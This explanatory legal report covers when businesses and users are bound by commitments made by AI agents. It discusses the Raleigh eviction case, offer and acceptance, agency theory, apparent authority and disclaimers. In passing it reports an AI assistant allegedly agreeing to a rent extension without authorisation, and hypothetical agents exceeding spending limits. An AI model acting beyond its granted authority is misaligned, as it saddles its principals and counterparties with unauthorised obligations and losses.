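# Reasonable Reliance on AI Agents in Contract and Agency Law

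## What does it mean to rely on an AI agent's commitment?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that deals with others or carries out tasks without a person approving each step. Businesses use AI agents to quote prices, grant discounts and extend deadlines, and some customers use them to place orders. Reasonable reliance means acting on a promise, statement or appearance that a sensible person in the same position would have trusted. If someone relies on an AI agent's commitment and the business using the agent later disowns it, contract and agency law largely determine who bears the loss.

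Most of that law is much older than AI agents. Contract law determines when a promise is binding, agency law determines when one person's words bind another, and the law of torts (civil wrongs) deals with false statements. In England, existing principles of contract and tort will govern liability for harm done by AI in most cases, according to a 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on law and technology. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises the statement in *AI and liability* (2026). In this report, "deployer" means the person or business for whom an AI agent acts, and "counterparty" means the party on the other side who wants to rely on what the AI agent said or did.

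### The Raleigh rent case

In November 2026, Laura Mack, a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, lost her home in a dispute of this kind. She owed Colony Townhome Apartments $3,934.17 in rent. On 8 November she received an email asking when she wanted to pay and answered that she would pay at the end of the month. The reply was, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works." She received an eviction notice on 16 November and had to leave on 19 November, eleven days before the date in the email. The fullest timeline is in *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay* (DRMahfouz, 2026), a Substack post that retells reporting by the local broadcaster WRAL, whose journalists read the emails.

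The emails are therefore the reliable part of the account. They closed with "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments", and one mentioned the hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling. The complex had told residents in December 2025 that a new AI agent, Olivia, could handle their rent and maintenance questions. Landymore reports in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (2026) that Olivia's messages are normally labeled as AI-written, but that these emails had no such label.

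Olivia probably wrote the emails, but this is still an allegation. It rests on the word of a leasing-office employee, who reportedly responded to Mack's complaint by saying that the AI assistant had sent the emails and had granted the extension by mistake. DRMahfouz notes that the company had not publicly confirmed this. The company also had not disclosed whether it had authorised Olivia to approve extensions, or whether any employee read the exchange before the eviction went ahead.

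Colony's public defence has little to do with AI. *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?* (Miraflor, 2026) reports that Colony's spokesperson, Alfred Leach, told WRAL on 24 November that Mack already knew of the pending eviction and that "a payment arrangement would not change the court-ordered lockout". The date of the court order therefore matters, and although no press account gives it, it can be roughly worked out. UNC School of Government's *Eviction Edition* explains that a North Carolina landlord cannot evict a residential tenant without a court process called summary ejectment. A magistrate decides the case, either side has ten calendar days to appeal, and a tenant who neither appeals nor moves out then faces a lockout by the sheriff, according to City of Raleigh's *Evictions and Foreclosures*. Counting back ten days from the lockout puts the magistrate's ruling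 no later than 9 November. If the notice of 16 November was the sheriff's letter that follows an unappealed judgment, the ruling came by 6 November, two days before the first email. Colony had quite possibly already won in court when "Colony Townhome Apartments" asked for a suitable date by email.

Mack went to the Wake County courthouse on 19 November but failed to stop the eviction. Four days later, Landymore wrote that Mack was in court trying to reverse it. *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) described her as still fighting it on 2 December. No ruling on the legal effect of the emails had emerged by then.

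### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract normally starts with an offer, meaning a proposal definite enough that the other side can close the deal by agreeing to it, and an acceptance of that offer. The Raleigh emails fit this pattern. The opening email was a request for a date, which is only an invitation to propose one. Mack then proposed the end of the month, and the reply "Works" was the acceptance.

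An objection that nobody in Colony's office meant to agree to anything would usually fail, because courts apply an objective test of agreement. They ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the words and conduct, whatever either party privately meant. The classic English statement is in *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a dispute over a sale of oats. Mr Justice Blackburn held that someone who behaves so that a reasonable person would think he was agreeing is in the same position as someone who really did agree. Virginia's highest court applied the same idea in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). It enforced the sale of a farm for $50,000, written on the back of a restaurant bill, although the seller insisted that he had been joking. The buyer could judge the seller's intentions only from what he saw.

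The test suits software rather well because a court can ask what a reasonable tenant would have made of these messages without deciding whether Olivia "intended" to grant an extension, or whether an AI model can intend anything. The signature, the knowledge of Mack's bathroom ceiling, and the direct answer to a proposal that the sender had asked for all favour Mack. The December 2025 announcement, from which residents could gather that software might answer questions about rent, counts against her, as do any court papers she had received by 8 November. A tenant who knew of a judgment against her might well wonder whether a one-line email could suspend it. But landlords do sometimes give tenants more time after winning in court, and an email asking for a payment date looks like an attempt to arrange that.

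The objective test also limits what Mack can claim. She told WRAL that she understood the exchange to give her until 30 November to pay or find somewhere else to live, according to Bored Panda's *Woman Gets Evicted Despite Having Written Confirmation Of Rent Extension*. The quoted reply covers only payment, so to claim that she could also stay until then, she would have to persuade a court that a reasonable reader would take agreement to a payment date as agreement not to evict her before it. That seems a fair inference, since an extension is worth little to a tenant whom the landlord can evict in the meantime.

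### Principal, legal agent and actual authority

A company can make promises only through someone or something else, so whether a promise binds it is a question of authority as well as agreement. In agency law, a principal is a person who authorises another person, the legal agent, to act for them. ("Agent" in "AI agent" is a technical label and implies nothing about legal status.) Actual authority is the power that the principal has really given. It can be express, as when a landlord tells a leasing clerk to settle payment dates with tenants who are behind on rent. It can also be implied, as when a landlord appoints a leasing manager and so gives them the powers the job ordinarily needs without listing them. A promise within actual authority binds the principal even if the counterparty never knew the instructions.

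If the same analysis applies to Olivia, the evidence would be the instructions that Colony or its supplier wrote for the software, the tools they connected to it, and perhaps how staff had treated similar extensions before. An AI agent that has permission to answer questions about rent, but not to agree to new payment dates, can still write "works". If that is what happened, Olivia would have had no actual authority to grant the extension. Mack would then have to turn to apparent authority, the power to bind a principal that exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead a counterparty to reasonably believe the agent has authority.

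### Contract, estoppel and misrepresentation

A counterparty in Mack's position could seek a remedy in three ways, which differ in what she must prove and what she can recover.

The most direct route is to enforce a binding contract. Besides agreement and authority, common-law courts require consideration, something of value given in exchange for the promise. As far as the published emails show, Mack offered only to pay money she already owed. The House of Lords considered a similar bargain in *Foakes v Beer* (1884). Mrs Beer had won a judgment against Dr Foakes and promised to take no further action if he paid by instalments. He paid the whole sum, but she then claimed interest and won, because his promise to pay an existing debt had given her nothing new. American courts generally start from the same rule, so Mack's contract claim could fail even if a human manager had written the email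 and meant it. A fresh promise from Mack, such as to leave quietly on 30 November if she could not pay, might have provided consideration, but none of the quoted emails contains one.

Estoppel avoids this difficulty by preventing a person from going back on a statement or promise after someone else has reasonably relied on it. The version for promises, promissory estoppel, needs no consideration. Its best-known English case, *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), also concerned rent. Mr Justice Denning said that a landlord who had agreed to halve the rent on a block of flats during the war could not afterwards demand the other half for those years. In the United States the standard formulation is section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. A promise binds if the person making it should have expected the other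 side to rely on it, the other side did rely, and only enforcement can avoid injustice.

How far a counterparty can use promissory estoppel depends on the jurisdiction. Since *Combe v Combe* (1951), English courts have treated it as a defence and have not allowed a claimant to sue on it alone. North Carolina's Court of Appeals took a similar position in *Home Electric v. Hall and Underdown* (1987), though most American states are more generous. This limit may matter less to Mack, since a tenant resisting a lockout is defending herself. She would still have to show what she did, or failed to do, because of the email. Without it, she might have borrowed the money sooner or found another apartment. If the magistrate ruled shortly before 8 November, she may also have let her ten days to appeal run out because she thought the matter was settled, which would be serious reliance.

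The remaining route is misrepresentation, which concerns false statements of fact. A promise about the future is not usually such a statement, but telling a tenant that a date "works" implies that the office has agreed to it. If no one there had agreed, the implied statement was false when the email was sent. The Taskforce considered such statements in its final text, due for release on 7 July according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that liability for negligent misstatement or deceit may arise where a person or company has adopted, authorised or held out the AI's statements as its own. The law firm Freshfields adds that liability is more likely where a business presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, and an email signed in the landlord's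 name closely fits that description.

Young argues in *When chatbots mislead* (2026), however, that the traditional rules of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, and that autonomous systems unsettle both. Her point applies most strongly to claims in deceit, where the claimant must show that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. It applies less to negligence claims because, as Freshfields observes, the fault can lie in human decisions about how to design, test and deploy the system. A British Columbia tribunal found for a customer on this basis in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer. Joel Cohn of the Office of the Tenant Advocate in Washington took a similar view of landlords. He told Forney's Findings, in *Despite unclear accountability rules housing providers implement AI leasing agents*, that misinformation from a landlord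 is generally punishable anyway and that "Having been AI-generated is no defense." The Taskforce's draft is less useful to someone who wants to enforce a deal, because it left contract formation out of scope, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* records.

### What each route is worth

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A furniture shop's AI agent agrees to sell a sofa worth £1,000 for £600. The buyer, who has not yet paid, hires a van for £30 to collect it, but the shop refuses to hand over the sofa.

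If there is a binding contract, the buyer has an expectation claim for enough money to put her where she would have been had the shop kept its word. She would have spent £630 and had a £1,000 sofa, a gain of £370. Instead she has lost £30, so she can claim £400, the difference between the sofa's value and its price. She cannot recover the van hire as well, because she would have paid for it anyway.

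If the shop is liable only for a false statement, damages are usually measured by reliance, which means the buyer gets enough money to put her where she would have been had she never heard the statement. She would have stayed at home and saved £30, so she can claim £30. An American court applying promissory estoppel could award either figure, because section 90 lets the judge limit the remedy as justice requires. In England, promissory estoppel would give her no claim, because she would be suing on the promise rather than defending herself.

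Most of the argument about AI agents' promises is about the £370 difference between those two sums. If the buyer had not yet hired the van, the sums would be £400 and nothing. Expectation damages let people plan around a deal as soon as they make it, and they give businesses a strong reason to control what their AI agents offer. The objection is that they can give a windfall to whoever first spots a software error, which is one reason courts have separate rules on pricing mistakes.

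Money is a poor substitute in Raleigh under either the expectation or the reliance measure. Mack's expectation claim would be for eleven more days in the apartment, or the cost of the hotel stay that replaced them, and perhaps for the chance to keep the tenancy by paying on time. The reliance claim would cover whatever Mack lost by planning around 30 November. Both claims could include some of the same hotel nights.

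### Who is relying on whom

In the Raleigh case, a business's AI agent dealt with a person. This is the most familiar setting so far, and it is increasingly common in housing, where landlords are using chatbots to manage their dealings with tenants (Bisaha, *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, 2026). The deployer controls the software's instructions and decides what label or disclaimer its messages carry, while the tenant sees only the messages. That imbalance makes it easier to call the tenant's reliance reasonable. A disclaimer can weaken her case, though its effect is uncertain. Forney's Findings describes one apartment building's leasing emails, which warn that rent may change, and Cohn was not sure that the warning would protect the landlord.

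The positions reverse when a customer's AI agent deals with a business. Say a shopper tells an AI agent to buy a sofa for under £700 and it orders one for £1,000. The shop is now the counterparty that wants to enforce the deal, and the deployer trying to get out of it is a consumer who may have only installed an app and typed an instruction. The shop cannot see that instruction, so it may be unable to tell a faulty order from a change of mind, and it has probably dealt with thousands of customers who wanted the more expensive sofa.

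When two AI agents deal with each other, it may be that no human reads the messages on either side. For example, a shopper's AI agent asks for a discount, the shop's AI agent grants 40 per cent, and both deployers learn of it from a confirmation email. The objective test still depends on how a reasonable person would read the messages, so a court would have to decide whether that hypothetical reader knows only what the two agents told each other or also what each deployer had told its own agent.

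## Is an AI agent an agent in the legal sense?

The common law currently treats an AI agent as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent, even when it does a legal agent's work, such as ordering stock or agreeing to a payment date. Several scholars think this view is a bad fit for software that chooses its own methods, and some would treat the software as a legal agent. The choice matters most when an AI agent does something its deployer never authorised. A principal can sometimes get out of a deal by showing that their legal agent lacked authority, but someone who used a tool has no such defence.

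### Why the common law says no

The usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the legal agent) will act on their behalf and under their control, and the legal agent consents. "Fiduciary" means that the legal agent must put the principal's interests first. The relationship therefore requires two persons who have both agreed to it.

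"Person" here covers companies and governments as well as human beings, because they can all hold rights and owe obligations, as Deborah DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. A computer program can do neither. DeMott was the Restatement's Reporter, or principal drafter, and comment e to section 1.04 likewise treats a program as neither a principal nor a legal agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later. He adds that the comment cites only one article in support and none of the earlier work on the other side.

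Better software would probably not change the rule by itself, because the common law demands very little ability from a legal agent. DeMott notes that even a child can make a contract that binds an adult principal, although the same contract might not bind the child. The child has legal personality, which even the most capable AI model lacks. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, observes that legal personality comes from a decision of the legislature, not from computing power. She adds that the requirement has a practical purpose, since a legal agent is liable for losses it causes to the principal or to outsiders and so must have assets of its own.

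A legislature could grant AI agents legal personality and require someone to fund them. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personality would be neither necessary nor sufficient. She points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position.

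Mik's essay reviews DeMott's latest article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), which applies the Restatement's position to today's systems. DeMott calls agentic AI "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and holds that it is the legal agent of neither. She also warns against borrowing selectively from agency law, whose rules apply together. For example, a principal who can rely on the limits of a legal agent's authority must also accept that the law may treat that agent's knowledge as the principal's own. Someone who calls software an "agent" to benefit from one rule may unintentionally become subject to the other. DeMott thinks apparent authority could still help counterparties, but Mik doubts it.

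### The insurer and its computer

In her earlier article, DeMott compared a program that makes contracts to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument. The user cannot compare it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving work to pursue personal business, for which the employer is not liable.

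A federal appeals court had reached a similar result decades earlier in *State Farm Mutual v. Bockhorst* (10th Cir. 1972). Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and went to tell him about the accident. Dame sent the cheque to the regional office but did not mention the accident or when he had received the payment. Without this information, State Farm's computer automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, about 45 minutes before the accident.

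The company posted the reinstatement to Bockhorst on 10 October. It did not tell him until 18 November that his cover had actually begun at about 1 p.m. on the day of the accident, when Dame collected the cheque. It argued in court that an unimaginative machine had unavoidably produced the earlier time, so State Farm had never intentionally given up its right to refuse cover. The court disagreed. Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the court held the company to the policy, leaving it exposed to a claim of more than $10,000.

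The decision is narrower than that line suggests. The deciding issue was waiver, the intentional surrender of a known right. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident by 6 October, four days before the notice went out. Witnesses testified that by the time the responsible department heard about the accident, the payment was already in the computer and nobody could remove it. But State Farm conceded that the payment would not have been entered if Dame had reported the accident. The court could therefore trace the error to human oversights.

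The *Bockhorst* court also assumed that a computer does only what its programmers direct it to do. That describes an insurer's billing system in 1969 fairly well, but not an AI agent that writes its own emails and decides which discount to offer. DeMott's version of the tool view does not need this assumption, because it makes the user of an instrument responsible for its faults even if nobody could have predicted them. A deployer who claims that its AI agent was unpredictable would therefore have some argument against *Bockhorst*, but little against DeMott's view.

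### The case for treating software as a legal agent

Lauren Scholz (2017) argues in *Algorithmic Contracts* that unpredictability should matter. She focuses on "black box" algorithms, whose decisions people cannot understand in advance and often cannot reconstruct afterwards. A financial firm may use one because it finds trades that no analyst would have considered. Scholz argues that a contract requires an outward sign of agreement to particular terms, and that a general wish to make profitable trades is not enough. She therefore regards it as a legal fiction to call such an algorithm a "mere tool", and says the same of the assumption that a sophisticated company can predict what its algorithm will do.

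Scholz proposes treating the algorithm as a "constructive agent", so that the law would attribute its contracts to the company as if it were a legal agent, on the basis that the company had authorised them in advance or ratified them afterwards. She makes this argument for deals between businesses, as she explained on the Oxford Law Blogs (2018). Samir Chopra and Laurence White had already suggested constructive agency in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), and they also argue for giving artificial agents legal personhood. Matthew Scherer (2018), whom Kolt quotes, adds that agency law fully anticipates that legal agents will use discretion and sometimes act against their instructions. On this argument, the law already has rules for software that does the same.

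Scholz's objection to the tool view is weaker than it first looks. Under the objective test, it is enough that a shop receiving an order for one sofa at £1,000 sees definite terms. People also bind themselves to standard terms they have never read. Scholz replies that they have at least chosen not to read a fixed document, whereas neither side knows beforehand what a black box algorithm will propose. But a contract needs definite terms only when the other side accepts, and the algorithm's terms are definite by then.

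Other critics think agency law is the wrong framework. Anthony Bellia (2001) objected that the relationship between a person and a bot with actual authority would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. Shawn Bayern (2021) argues that agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected actions by algorithms and adds ambiguities of its own. The most important disagreement that Kolt records is about autonomy. Chopra and White see agency as a continuum and think the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman (2021) argues almost the reverse: a principal is not responsible for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law would stop helping just when an AI agent went beyond its deployer's control.

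Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid much of this dispute in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should use objective standards, for example by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. In contract law, according to a summary by the digest site TinyFish, this approach means that a deployer cannot use ignorance of what the system did as a defense. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, complain that Ayres and Balkin's language makes software sound human, but acknowledge that the two end by asking which people should be responsible for using it. Despite the word "agents" in their title, Ayres and Balkin reach much the same result as the tool view.

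Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, borrows from agency law without asking courts to treat software as a legal agent. Kolt uses it to identify problems for users, such as an AI agent that has information they lack or passes a task to another AI agent. Desai and Riedl use it as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. They also criticise Kolt for focusing on harm to principals, since agency law exists partly to protect the third parties who deal with a legal agent. A counterparty trying to enforce a deal needs that protection most.

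### One unauthorised order under each view

Suppose the shopper whose AI agent ordered a £1,000 sofa despite a £700 limit owns a small hotel and refuses to take the sofa. The sofa costs the shop £650 and the shop can get more of them than it can sell, so losing the order costs it £350 in profit. Because she is buying for a business, she has no consumer's right to cancel.

On the tool view, the order is the owner's own act, as if she had typed it herself. A reasonable shop would read it as an order at £1,000, so it binds her and the shop can claim £350. She cannot plead lack of authority, because only a person can be given authority and the tool is not a person. Her private £700 limit does not affect the shop's claim. She would need a defence open to any buyer who places a wrong order, such as mistake.

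The legal agent view is easier to follow if we first imagine a human assistant placing the order. Vague instructions can give an assistant wide actual authority. In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss wants an urgent document to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and the assistant probably has authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. The hotel's assistant has no such discretion to exceed a £700 limit, so spending £1,000 breaches the duty in section 8.09 of the Restatement to stay within actual authority.

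The order then binds the owner only if the assistant had apparent authority or the owner ratifies the purchase, for instance by deciding to keep the sofa. Otherwise she owes nothing, but the shop can still sue the assistant. Someone who makes a contract in another person's name impliedly promises that they have authority to do so, a rule that English law has recognised since *Collen v Wright* (1857) and that the Restatement includes in section 6.10. The shop can claim its £350 on that promise. If apparent authority binds the owner, she pays the shop and can recover her loss from the assistant. In both cases the assistant, who ignored the limit, bears the loss if they can pay.

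If an AI agent takes the assistant's place, the owner can still plead lack of authority, but the shop has no assistant to sue. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II* that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. Unless the shop can prove apparent authority, it loses £350 because of a limit it could not see. Scholz's concept of a constructive agent could leave the shop in the same position, since it is hard to say that an owner who set a £700 limit authorised a purchase at £1,000.

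The tool view puts the loss on the owner, who chose the software and decided to let it place orders without her approval. That seems the better result. The defence of lack of authority is tolerable in ordinary agency law partly because the third party can still sue the agent, but an AI agent cannot be sued.

### Suing the company behind the AI agent

The owner may want to pass her loss on to the developer, the company that trained the model or built the AI agent. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings still applies when an AI system serves purely as a tool. But courts developed that law mainly for injuries and damaged property, and they often refuse to apply it to purely financial losses, such as overpaying for a sofa. The owner would probably have to rely on her contract with the developer. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper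 submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, notes that providers' terms of service often cap liability and require arbitration.

The same paper suggests that the legal agent could instead be the company that provides the service. A company is a legal person, can agree to act for someone, and usually has assets. In the paper's hypothetical example, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. LitAI would be the writer's legal agent and would take full responsibility for what its software did. If the hotel owner had hired a buying service of this kind and then argued that it lacked authority, the shop could sue the company providing the service.

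This works only if the company has agreed to act on the customer's behalf and under her control, and many developers would say they merely supply software. Control is also divided, because the companies that train, host and adapt a model all give it instructions, some of which override the user's. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks the tools to deal with developers, whose influence over an AI agent is persistent and hard to see even while it is supposedly acting for the user.

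In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an employment discrimination case, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether the claim was right. The alleged agent was Workday, a company with assets, and not its software.

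## When does apparent authority bind a business to what its AI agent offered?

Apparent authority can bind a business to a deal it never authorised if the business itself gave the counterparty good reason to think it had. Courts developed the doctrine for human agents such as brokers, clerks and company directors. Lawyers now apply it to AI agents, at least by analogy, because many disputes over chatbot offers depend on whether the customer could reasonably believe the software had permission to make the offer.

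### The three elements

Under sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, apparent authority requires a manifestation by the principal, meaning words or conduct from which others could infer that someone has authority to act for it. The counterparty must reasonably believe in that authority, and the belief must be traceable to the manifestation.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal, here the business, says or does. Suppose a furniture shop's AI agent writes, "I'm authorised to give you 40 per cent off." That statement alone does not establish apparent authority. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, provides that apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's acts. The customer has to point to something the shop did, such as putting the AI agent on its website as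 a sales assistant.

The Second Circuit's *FDIC v. Providence College* (1997), which applied New York law, illustrates all three elements well. Crossland Savings Bank was lending money to two construction companies that were removing asbestos from the college's buildings, and it wanted the college to guarantee the loans. Joseph Byron, the college's Vice President for Business Affairs and a close friend of the companies' president, signed a guaranty for up to $621,000 without actual authority to do so. When the bank lost money on the later loans, it sued the college.

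The college made a manifestation by giving Byron a title and duties comparable to those of a chief financial officer. The evidence was barely enough to trace the bank's belief to that title. The form did not mention the title, and nobody at the bank remembered relying on the title. But letters showing it were in the loan file, and a bank officer testified that he would have read the whole file before approving the later loans.

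The bank lost because its belief was unreasonable. The same officer had never seen a college guarantee a commercial company's loan, and an expert witness could not recall one in 38 years of banking. The guaranty also covered the companies' future debts, including debts for work that had nothing to do with the college. The court held that the bank should have asked whether Byron could sign because the transaction was so unusual, and it reversed the judgment against the college.

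### The English version

English courts use a similar test, from *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A property company's board let one director, Kapoor, run the business as if he were its managing director, although it had never appointed him to that post. He hired a firm of architects, and when the company refused to pay them, the Court of Appeal ruled that it had to.

Lord Justice Diplock set four conditions in that case. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, restated them in 2019:

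- someone represented to the counterparty that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract;
- whoever made that representation had actual authority to manage the business, either generally or in the matter concerned;
- the representation induced the counterparty to make the contract;
- the company's constitution did not prevent it from making such a contract or delegating the power to do so.

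Legislation has since made the last condition much less important in the United Kingdom. The condition about who made the representation is more likely to cause problems with AI agents. If a shop's website manager adds an AI sales assistant to the site, the shop has probably represented that the assistant can deal with customers. If a temporary employee connects an AI agent to the shop's messaging account without telling anyone, it is harder to show that someone with the necessary authority made a representation.

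A business can make the representation through conduct as well as words. In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt explained that placing an agent in a position that usually carries authority for the transaction can be enough. Maitland Chambers' *Racing UK Ltd v Doncaster Racecourse Ltd* (2004) describes a case in which a council had to honour an agreement signed by a racecourse company's chief executive, who had no actual authority, because the council had represented by its conduct that he did.

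The Privy Council also recognised a narrow exception for an employee who cannot approve a transaction but whom the employer puts forward to tell outsiders that someone else has approved it. In *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), a Jamaican pension scheme's administrators led a member to believe that his transfer into the scheme had gone through. The trustees had never approved the transfer, but the court held them to it. Many businesses use chatbots to announce decisions in this way. A customer could therefore accept that a chatbot has no power to extend a deadline and still argue that the business had made it the official channel for announcing extensions.

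### When the business did nothing

A business that made no manifestation can still be liable by estoppel under section 2.05 of the Restatement. It is liable if it intentionally or carelessly caused the belief that a deal was on its account, or if it knew that people held this belief and might act on it but did not take reasonable steps to tell them the truth. In both cases, the counterparty must have justifiably changed their position to their detriment, which the Restatement's definition of apparent authority does not require.

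Suppose, for example, that a web contractor leaves a test version of an AI agent running on an old page of the furniture shop's site without the shop's knowledge. Three customers then email the shop about discounts the agent has promised them, and the shop ignores the emails for a week. A fourth customer who hires a van that week to collect a discounted sofa has a fair claim in estoppel. After a judgment in Singapore, the marine insurer Gard similarly advised shipowners that an owner who merely suspects someone is posing as its agent may have to investigate and correct any false impression.

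Courts do not always distinguish between apparent authority, apparent agency and agency by estoppel. In *The Double Doctrine Agent*, Wade (2007) calls their application of these doctrines inconsistent and confusing. A customer's lawyer would therefore usually plead more than one.

### What creates the appearance of authority?

Putting a company's branding on an AI agent is a manifestation, but often a narrow one. In *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024) imagine a link that invites customers with order problems to chat with a "Customer Smart Assistant". Customers could reasonably take the assistant to be an approved source of answers about their orders, but they would have less reason to think it could change the terms of sale. The lawyers suggest that a retailer could resist being held to a chatbot's promise of free international shipping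 if it had presented the chatbot only as a way to track parcels.

Human agents' authority can be limited in the same way. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, takes an example from *Great Expectations*. The lawyer Mr Jaggers hands Pip £500 from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry back Pip's thanks. Jaggers seems to be the benefactor's agent for delivering money but not for receiving messages.

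Outsiders can normally infer some of a person's authority from a job title, because they know roughly what a finance director or a shop manager is allowed to do. Nobody yet knows what an "AI sales assistant" is usually allowed to do. A court would probably start with the authority a human in the same job would usually have, especially if the software used a human name and no label identified it as AI. That starting point could shift as business practice changes. If most furniture shops let their AI agents take 10 per cent off, a customer can reasonably expect another furniture shop's AI agent to have the same authority.

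Access to the customer's file is also evidence of authority. An AI agent can mention a loan balance, or the hole in a Raleigh tenant's ceiling, only if someone gave it that information, most likely the business. The customer is then relying on the business's own conduct as well as the software's statements. But this evidence is limited, since a call-centre clerk can see a customer's debt without having the power to cancel it.

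The best evidence of apparent authority is that the business has honoured similar deals before. If a furniture shop has accepted its AI agent's 15 per cent discount on a café owner's last three orders, she has good reason to trust the same offer on a fourth. Suppose the shop then withdraws the agent's permission to give discounts without telling her, and a fault causes the agent to offer her 15 per cent again. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and it ends only when she can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission.

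But the earlier deals help her only if she knew about them. In its 2019 case, the Privy Council gave no weight to two earlier memoranda that the directors concerned had signed, partly because there was no evidence that the counterparty had seen them. A customer who learns only during a lawsuit that the shop honoured other people's discounts has the same problem.

### When must a customer check?

According to the Second Circuit, a counterparty under New York law has to inquire into an agent's apparent authority only if the circumstances are suspicious, the transaction is extraordinary, or its novelty suggests a danger of fraud. In practice, this is milder than the New York courts' statement that anyone who deals with an agent does so at their own peril. The Second Circuit treated the duty to inquire as another way of asking whether reliance was reasonable, and it put the burden of proof on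 the party who had relied.

English law is similar. Fountain Court Chambers' *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) concludes from cases about banks and fraudulent payments that a duty of inquiry arises only when something triggers it. According to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare duty redefined*, once the duty arises, a counterparty who fails to make the checks a reasonable person would have made cannot rely on apparent authority.

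Whether a term is extraordinary depends on what this business and others like it normally do. A 15 per cent discount on a sofa is routine, and 50 per cent is plausible in a clearance sale, but 80 per cent off a new, made-to-order sofa should make most people question the offer. The benefit to the business matters less. Removing asbestos was important to Providence College, but it was still not normal for a college to guarantee a builder's debts.

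A limit that the counterparty has seen can damage its claim just as much. In the Privy Council's 2019 case, the court held that Joenoes, a director, had no apparent authority when he signed an agreement to sell his company's only asset. The buyer had read the company's bye-laws and knew that such a decision belonged to the board. It never asked for a board resolution, though the lower court had pointed out that one would not have been difficult or expensive to produce. Joenoes and a fellow director also stood to receive over $500,000 that they had almost no other hope of recovering.

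A personal interest like this is a classic warning sign with human agents. An AI agent does not take commissions or do favours for friends, so customers rarely have that warning. But a customer who has spent an hour pressing a chatbot for a concession, or has told it to agree with everything, knows why it agreed and cannot easily say that its answer reflected the business's wishes.

Checking with the AI agent is usually worthless, because an agent cannot create its own authority by claiming to have it. The *Kelly v Fraser* exception might help if the business has told customers to use the chatbot to confirm what the business has approved. Otherwise, the customer should ask a person. How much trouble they must take presumably depends on the sum. Few judges would expect a customer to call about £30 off a lamp, but a call is little trouble for an £8,000 order. A business that has removed its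 phone number and sends every inquiry back to the chatbot would have a weak argument that the customer should have called.

### Do disclaimers work?

A clear and specific limit that the customer sees before relying on the AI agent will often defeat apparent authority. In the English precedent, *Overbrooke Estates v Glencombe Properties* (1974), a prospective buyer telephoned the auctioneers before an auction, and they allegedly gave misleading answers about the local authority's plans for the property. isurv's *Overbrooke Estates Ltd v Glencombe Properties Ltd* records that the auction catalogue had stated that the auctioneers had no authority to make any representation about the property. Mr Justice Brightman held that a principal may publicly limit an agent's apparent authority in this way, and the seller won.

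A shop could copy the catalogue by writing above the chat box, "This assistant cannot agree discounts." A customer who has read that has no good reason to trust a discount the assistant offers without checking it. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is weaker because customers cannot tell from it which answers the shop will stand behind. If it covers every answer equally, they can only ignore it or stop using the service. Helms and colleagues recommend stating expressly that the chatbot cannot bind the company, and think warnings about false output could also help. But they acknowledge that such warnings might undermine the chatbot's purpose, which is to save staff from answering routine questions.

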